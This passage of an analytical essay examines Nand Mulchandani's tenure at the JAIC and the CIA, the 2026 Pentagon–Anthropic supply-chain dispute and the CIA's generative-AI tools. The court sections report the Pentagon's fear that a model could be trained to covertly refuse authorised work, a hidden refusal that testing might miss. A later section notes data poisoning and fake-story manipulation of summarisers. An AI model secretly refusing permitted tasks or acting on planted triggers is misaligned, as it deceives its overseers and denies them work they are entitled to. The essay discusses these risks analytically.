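Two years later, Mulchandani said at his July briefing that the JAIC had had "overwhelming support and interest" from the technology industry. He said the center had contracts and work under way with all the major technology and AI companies, including Google.

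That September, Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer and Mulchandani's superior, said that the JAIC was working with more than 120 companies (Deasy, in *DOD CIO Remarks at DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*). He spoke of a "new era of cooperation". Breaking Defense reported that more than 3,000 people, many of them from the private sector, had signed up for the online conference where Deasy was speaking.

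Both figures are evidence of interest, but they are weak evidence about refusals. Deasy's 120 companies included subcontractors, and he did not break them down by the kind of work they did. Signing up for an online conference involves no commitment. It would be more useful to know how many of the companies the Pentagon most wanted had turned it down, and why.

Google's return to Pentagon work also does not show that it had changed its mind about Maven. In May 2020 Google Cloud won a Pentagon contract for Anthos, a product for managing software across several companies' clouds. Mulchandani told VentureBeat that the contract was a general-purpose deal made through another Pentagon office, the Defense Innovation Unit. Someone who had resigned over Maven's work on drone footage might have had no objection to Anthos.

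Some technology companies are willing to sell to the Pentagon but are put off by its bureaucracy, which Breaking Defense called a nightmare, while others object to how the military would use their products. The JAIC's staged payments and ready-made contracts could ease the bureaucratic problem, but they would not resolve engineers' ethical objections, and faster contracting might even lead engineers to object sooner.

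Mulchandani answered ethical objections by arguing that the United States governs military AI far more strictly than China or Russia. He also told VentureBeat that decision support was easy to deploy without the ethical issues that AI raises elsewhere. This might reassure someone worried about autonomous weapons, but Google's employees objected to Maven even though it was decision support, analysing footage for people to act on. Being more careful than China also does little to answer an employee who does not want to help choose targets for anyone.

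Mulchandani was mostly right that technology companies would work with the Pentagon. When he left in March 2022, he said that the JAIC and American technology companies had built and deployed "dozens of key products" (JAIC, 2022). Google now has a new Pentagon AI contract, and Nolan judges that its employees appear to have limited leverage over the company.

### Anthropic's two exclusions

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a harder case because Anthropic wanted to work with the military and procurement was not the obstacle. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the CDAO, the JAIC's successor, gave it an agreement worth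 up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The military used Claude in its operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

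Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

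In 2020, Mulchandani cited the Constitution and privacy laws to explain why the United States does not build systems like China's. If Anthropic's surveillance objection is right and the law has fallen behind, a promise to use AI only lawfully offers less protection than he suggested. Mulchandani, who still advises the CIA, does not appear to have commented publicly on the dispute.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He later said that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the pro-administration America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects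 to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders cannot then be certain what they will be able to do.

The most practical evidence for this comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits. Nobody would want to wait for a company's permission during a missile attack. But this is a reason to buy from another company or to agree on exceptions in advance, and the Pentagon went much further than either.

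### The supply chain risk designation

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

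Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notice Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower and excluded it from supplying national security systems. Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, calls the designation unprecedented against an American company.

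One of the laws the Pentagon used defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael argued in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He told CNBC that the designation was "not meant to be punitive", according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Pentagon CTO Warns Anthropic's Claude AI Could 'Pollute' US Military Supply Chain*.

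Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She noted that after delivering a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's queries. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, writing "we are very close here". Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

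On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result on the other law, upholding the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

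These rulings conflict less on the technology than they seem to. Anthropic cannot access or alter a model that the Pentagon already has, but it does train the next one, and it could in principle train that one to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, but their tests might miss a hidden refusal. That is a real technical problem, but it applies to every supplier. Anthropic differed from the others because the Pentagon distrusted it, and Lin thought this distrust came mostly from Anthropic's criticism.

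Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

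### Replacing a supplier

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic by September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. This supports a modest version of Mulchandani's claim about access, that the Pentagon can find enough good suppliers even if one drops out. His stronger claim, that it has access to everything American companies make, did not hold for Google's work on Maven in 2018 and does not hold for Claude now.

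Replacing a supplier also has drawbacks. The move took more than six months, and the Pentagon gave up a model whose capabilities Hegseth himself had called "exquisite". Minevich (2026), in *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*, argues that the government may have weakened America's most advanced AI company while the country is competing with China. The technology trade association CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of new uncertainty for other contractors. A company deciding whether to sell to the Pentagon now has to consider that it could lose more than the contract if they disagree over terms.

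It is less clear how different the replacements' terms are. According to Duffy, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal shortly after the break and said it had secured all the safety terms Anthropic wanted and more. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety arrangements as "safety theater". If every leading developer insisted on Anthropic's two exclusions, the Pentagon would have to accept them, compel a company to supply it, or use a weaker model. In March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but both companies have signed Pentagon deals.

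## Generative AI and technology strategy at the CIA

During his years at the Pentagon, Mulchandani urged the military to make better use of commercially available technology. He brought the same idea to the CIA in 2022, which has much more reason than the military to limit its contact with outsiders.

William Burns, who became CIA director in early 2021, created the post of chief technology officer as part of a wider turn towards technology. He also made China a core priority and set up a mission center for technology and other issues that cross borders. The CIA (2022) announced on 29 April that it had appointed Mulchandani to make sure the agency used cutting-edge innovations and to look out for future ones. Burns said he had prioritised technology since his confirmation and that the post was "a very important part of that effort".

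In Fast Company's March 2023 interview *The CIA's CTO and deputy director explain the future of spying*, CIA deputy director David Cohen said the agency had world-class experts on foreign weapons, but that fields such as semiconductors, wireless networks and biotechnology were becoming areas of conflict too. He wanted someone to look "over the horizon" at what the agency might use and what an adversary might use against the United States. Fast Company added that several former officers had criticised the CIA for adopting new technology slowly.

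### The technology strategy

Mulchandani spent most of his first year working on a technology strategy. Then, in March 2023, he gave the CIA's podcast, *The Langley Files*, his first interview in the post. The hosts were friendly colleagues, and he talked more about themes than about projects, budgets or deadlines.

Mulchandani told Fast Company that Burns and Cohen had asked him for "two big pivots". One was a "one CIA" approach, in which the agency's many small technology projects would together form a common platform. He thought AI in particular needed this, for reasons similar to those behind the JAIC's Joint Common Foundation. The other was technology forecasting. The CIA had long produced two-year and five-year outlooks on global security, but he called doing the same for technology "a brand-new thing".

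The common platform's scale conflicts with the need for secrecy, a problem that the Pentagon had to a lesser degree. Mulchandani said on the podcast that traditional spying is small, targeted and hard to notice, while everything that makes a technology company succeed depends on scale. Suppose fifty officers abroad use the same concealed messaging app. One app is cheaper to maintain than fifty, but a foreign security service that finds it on one phone can then look for it on other phones. He called combining the two approaches "a huge challenge" and did not offer a solution.

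Software should be easier to scale at headquarters, where foreign police won't inspect it. Even there, the CIA divides its information into compartments so that each employee sees only part of it. Mulchandani said in a 2024 interview that much of this separation exists for legal reasons, not for security (Bajak, 2024, *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*). A common platform therefore can't pool all the agency's information, however well it is protected. He mentioned new methods of combining data while keeping it encrypted, but did not say whether the CIA used them.

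The strategy also had to deal with what the CIA calls ubiquitous technical surveillance. Cameras, biometric checks and mobile phones now make it possible to watch an officer almost constantly. Mulchandani wanted to "turn the tables" by using the same technologies to speed up the CIA's work, though he gave no examples.

Mulchandani was most emphatic about partnerships, saying "We are nothing without the private industry." He wanted a more open culture to go with them, and started with his own office, which had about 400 small rooms full of safes and paper. He had most of the walls removed, held meetings in the open and invited outside speakers. All Global News' *CIA's First CTO Nand Mulchandani and the Trump Transition*, a reworded version of an interview from around the end of 2024, describes a new programme to tell investors and startups about the agency's problems. Intelligence agencies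 had usually kept their problems to themselves.

The CIA continued to pursue these themes after Burns and Mulchandani left. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said that emerging technologies had been his top priority, alongside China, since he became director 18 months earlier. The CIA now has a single office for dealing with companies and is standardising data across the agency. In February, the CIA (2026) announced a new framework for buying commercial technology. It is hard to say how much of this is due to Mulchandani, since he was one of several senior officials who wanted it.

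### The "crazy, drunk friend"

When the podcast came out, ChatGPT was about three months old. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given a question, the program calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

Suppose someone asks a language model for a foreign general's date of birth. If the date appears often in the training text, the model will probably produce the right one. If it hardly appears, the model may still produce a date, because a date usually follows such a question. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Developers can make hallucinations rarer, such as by having the model search documents and cite them, but the model can still misread what it finds.

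At the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in September 2023, Mulchandani said that experts suffer from "conceptual blindness", becoming less aware of what lies outside their field as they specialise, according to Breaking Defense's *Treat AI as your 'crazy drunk friend,' not like 'peanut butter'* (2023). He argued that a strange answer from an AI system, even a wrong one, can push them to look at a problem differently. He therefore recommended treating AI as "the crazy drunk friend", whose remarks may prompt a good idea but should not be taken as authoritative.

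He also warned against applying AI equally to everything, which he compared to spreading peanut butter. The table below shows how he sorted the tasks in his 2023 and 2024 remarks.

| Task | Mulchandani's view | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding patterns in large amounts of data | Very suitable | This is what AI does well, and much of intelligence analysis consists of it |
| Brainstorming | Suitable | Odd suggestions take experts beyond their usual ideas |
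| Summarising news and other public material | Suitable, and the CIA's main use of language models | No analyst can read it all |
| Precise mathematics, or designing an aircraft or skyscraper | Not yet suitable | "Close enough" is not good enough |
| Judging the importance of a piece of intelligence | A job for human experts | It takes judgment, including about the people who supplied it |

The mathematics example is out of date, since AI systems now do research-level mathematics. But how they do it fits his broader argument quite well. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a system can fail many times without doing much harm.

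An invented example shows why the time needed to check a language model's answers matters. An analyst notices that a foreign fertiliser plant has doubled its electricity use, and asks a model for ten possible explanations. She tests each one against satellite images and trade records, which takes ten minutes per explanation. Nine are wrong, but the tenth, which she would not have thought of, is correct. The plant has started making an ingredient for explosives, and finding that out was worth the 100 minutes she spent checking.

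Suppose she asks the same model for ten facts about the plant, such as its owner and the year it opened, and nine are wrong again. To find the correct one she has to look up all ten, and then she no longer needs the model. If she doesn't check, nine false statements go into her report.

A lookup tool saves time only when it is accurate enough to use without checking every answer. If a correct answer saves ten minutes and an undetected error takes ten hours to fix, the tool has to be right more than 98% of the time to break even, whereas the brainstorming tool was worth using when it was right 10% of the time.

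Real hypotheses are often much harder to test. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defense intelligence officer, compares intelligence analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which an opponent steals some pieces and adds others from a different puzzle (Bajak, 2024, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*). If the plant's owners have planted evidence for one of the nine wrong explanations, ruling it out could take months and put an informant at risk. Mulchandani said that models can be biased and too narrowly focused, which he called the "rabbit hole" problem. A model's ten suggestions may therefore all be versions of one idea.

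The comparison with a drunk friend is also flawed, because people can usually tell when a friend is drunk, but a language model's false statements are as fluent as its true ones. An analyst who has heard the advice will know to be suspicious in general but not which sentence to doubt.

The advice is hardest to apply to summaries, the use Mulchandani called most important. A summary has to be accurate, so it is more like a lookup than brainstorming. He said analysts then examine the specifics and must be able to explain the data they cite "with full certainty". This checking should catch a false statement that an analyst wants to use, but it will not catch an important article that the summary left out, which was also the risk with the JAIC's Fire Support Cognitive Assistant.

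### Osiris and the other known tools

By May 2024, the CIA had disclosed one large language model tool in wide use, Osiris, which it built for all 18 US intelligence agencies. Osiris writes annotated summaries of open-source material, meaning unclassified information that is public or commercially available, and analysts can then ask it questions through a chatbot. Thousands of analysts used it, according to Bajak, and Mulchandani called it "an absolute home run". The Cipher Brief's 2026 commentary *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes Osiris as still in use.

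Osiris used several commercial models, which Mulchandani would not name. He said the CIA was trying nearly all the leading models and had not committed to any vendor, because each new release overtook the last. The policy looks even more sensible after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Michael Ellis, Ratcliffe's deputy, said in April 2026 that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

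Nover's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* describes another tool, a chatbot that lets analysts talk with simulated foreign presidents and prime ministers. It became public shortly before the Senate confirmed Ratcliffe. Mulchandani praised it as quick and cheap to deploy. His own advice implies that it would be good for rehearsing a negotiation but poor for predicting what a leader will actually do. If a simulated president threatens to close a border, that might give an analyst a useful idea, but it isn't evidence that the real president is considering it.

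Some of the most impressive figures come from outside the CIA. In 2019 the contractor Rhombus Power used AI, including generative AI, to study Chinese fentanyl trafficking for the Defense Intelligence Agency. Bajak reports that it identified twice as many companies and 400% more people in illegal or suspicious trade than human analysts had working alone. These figures count what the system flagged, and they would be more informative with the number it flagged wrongly. Rhombus also predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty. One correct forecast is encouraging, but many would be needed to show that events the company rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time.

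Officials acknowledged several risks. An adversary could steal a model, or poison it by planting material in its training data that later causes it to malfunction. Models may also contain personal data that officers have no authority to see. John Beieler, the AI lead at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told Bajak that nobody could guarantee that they had removed a specific piece of information from a model. Adversaries were also already spreading deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, to damage US interests.

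An adversary might be able to mislead a tool like Osiris without poisoning its model. They could publish the same false story on fifty websites, and the tool might treat them as fifty independent reports in its summary. Human analysts can make the same mistake, but a specialist who reads the articles may notice that many of the websites are new.

Secrecy makes it hard to judge how well the CIA's generative AI tools work. Mulchandani would not say whether the agency used generative AI for anything major on classified networks. The CIA also did not tell reporters which technology the leaders chatbot used, whether contractors had worked on it or how the agency protected the conversations. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because naming a model would tell an adversary which one to attack. But neither the number of users nor Mulchandani's praise shows how accurate Osiris is. Since Osiris uses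 only unclassified material, the CIA could probably publish its error rate without revealing secrets.

### AI coworkers, agents and "smart risks"

Mulchandani's advice was about the models of 2023 and 2024, which he said he would not "yet" trust with precise work. He may well see today's models differently. After he left the CIA in June 2025, *CIA's first CTO calls it quits after three years* (Targett, 2025) included a line, apparently from him, that technology was starting to "hungrily consume" intelligence and national security. HumanX, an AI conference, listed him as a speaker in April 2026.

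The CIA has given AI a larger role. Its AI strategy once had three pillars: understanding adversaries' AI, improving the agency's internal operations, and managing AI responsibly. GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says* reported a fourth, direct support for core missions such as intelligence collection and covert action. Lakshmi Raman, the chief AI officer, wants AI to be "available all the time" in officers' everyday work. This is compatible with the peanut butter warning if officers know when not to use it, but constant availability makes it easier to spread AI over everything.

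Ellis said at an event in April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which organised the event, calls the report "AI-assisted" in its *AI+Intelligence Summit*. The two descriptions could imply different levels of human scrutiny, since someone who writes a report with AI's help has presumably thought about every sentence, whereas someone approving a generated report may only have skimmed it.

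Ellis also said that AI "coworkers" would help to draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment, and some busy readers read little else. Ellis said that AI would not do the analysts' thinking. But drafting a conclusion is a large part of thinking it through, and an analyst who starts from a fluent AI draft may never work out what she would have concluded on her own.

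Today's models make fewer mistakes than those of 2023, but people may check them less as a result. To use invented numbers again, suppose a tool makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 statements. An analyst who checks every statement and catches nine in ten mistakes will miss ten. If a better tool makes only ten mistakes in 1,000 statements, and she therefore checks only one statement in ten, she will miss about nine. She saves a great deal of time, but her reports are hardly any more accurate. As with targeting tools, the agency could measure this problem by planting errors in practice drafts.

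In a speech in June 2026, Ratcliffe told technology companies that the CIA could not wait for a "risk-free approach" because none exists, and that it would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". Large technology purchases used to take up to 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases in six months, and has made nearly 400 in half a year. Ratcliffe did not say whether the six months include the security assessment, which is one of the few chances to notice that someone has tampered with a model.

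Mulchandani would probably agree with most of this. He had spent years complaining about slow procurement, and he said in 2024 that the CIA was "all in 100%" on generative AI. But he also sorted tasks by how much an error would matter, which Ratcliffe did not do in his speech. Ratcliffe was addressing suppliers, though, and the agency's internal rules may be more careful. Correcting course also depends on finding out about mistakes. Users complain the same day if office software fails, but the CIA may not find out for years, if ever, that it was wrong about a foreign leader's plans.

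Ratcliffe said that "only people can decide which path to follow", but how much people will have to decide is less settled. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that President Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security did not directly specify how much human involvement AI tools require. It also reported that the Pentagon's revised principles would let AI initiate action while a human monitors it, whereas a human now takes the first step.

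The "drunk friend" advice is least useful for AI agents, because it assumes that a person hears each suggestion before anyone acts on it. Ellis expects CIA officers to manage teams of these agents within a decade. An agent carries out a series of steps by itself, using the result of one step in the next. It might search foreign newspapers, choose the relevant articles, translate them and file a summary, and the officer might read only the summary. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will make at least one mistake in about 18% of 20-step tasks. Agents can catch some of their own errors, so the real figure could be much lower, but an officer who sees only the end result has little way of knowing whether the agent made a mistake.

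The warning about peanut butter is easier to apply to agents. The CIA could let an agent work alone on tasks where an officer can check or undo the result with little effort, such as sorting documents by topic. It would need a person to approve each step where a mistake is permanent, such as sending a message to an informant in a hostile country.
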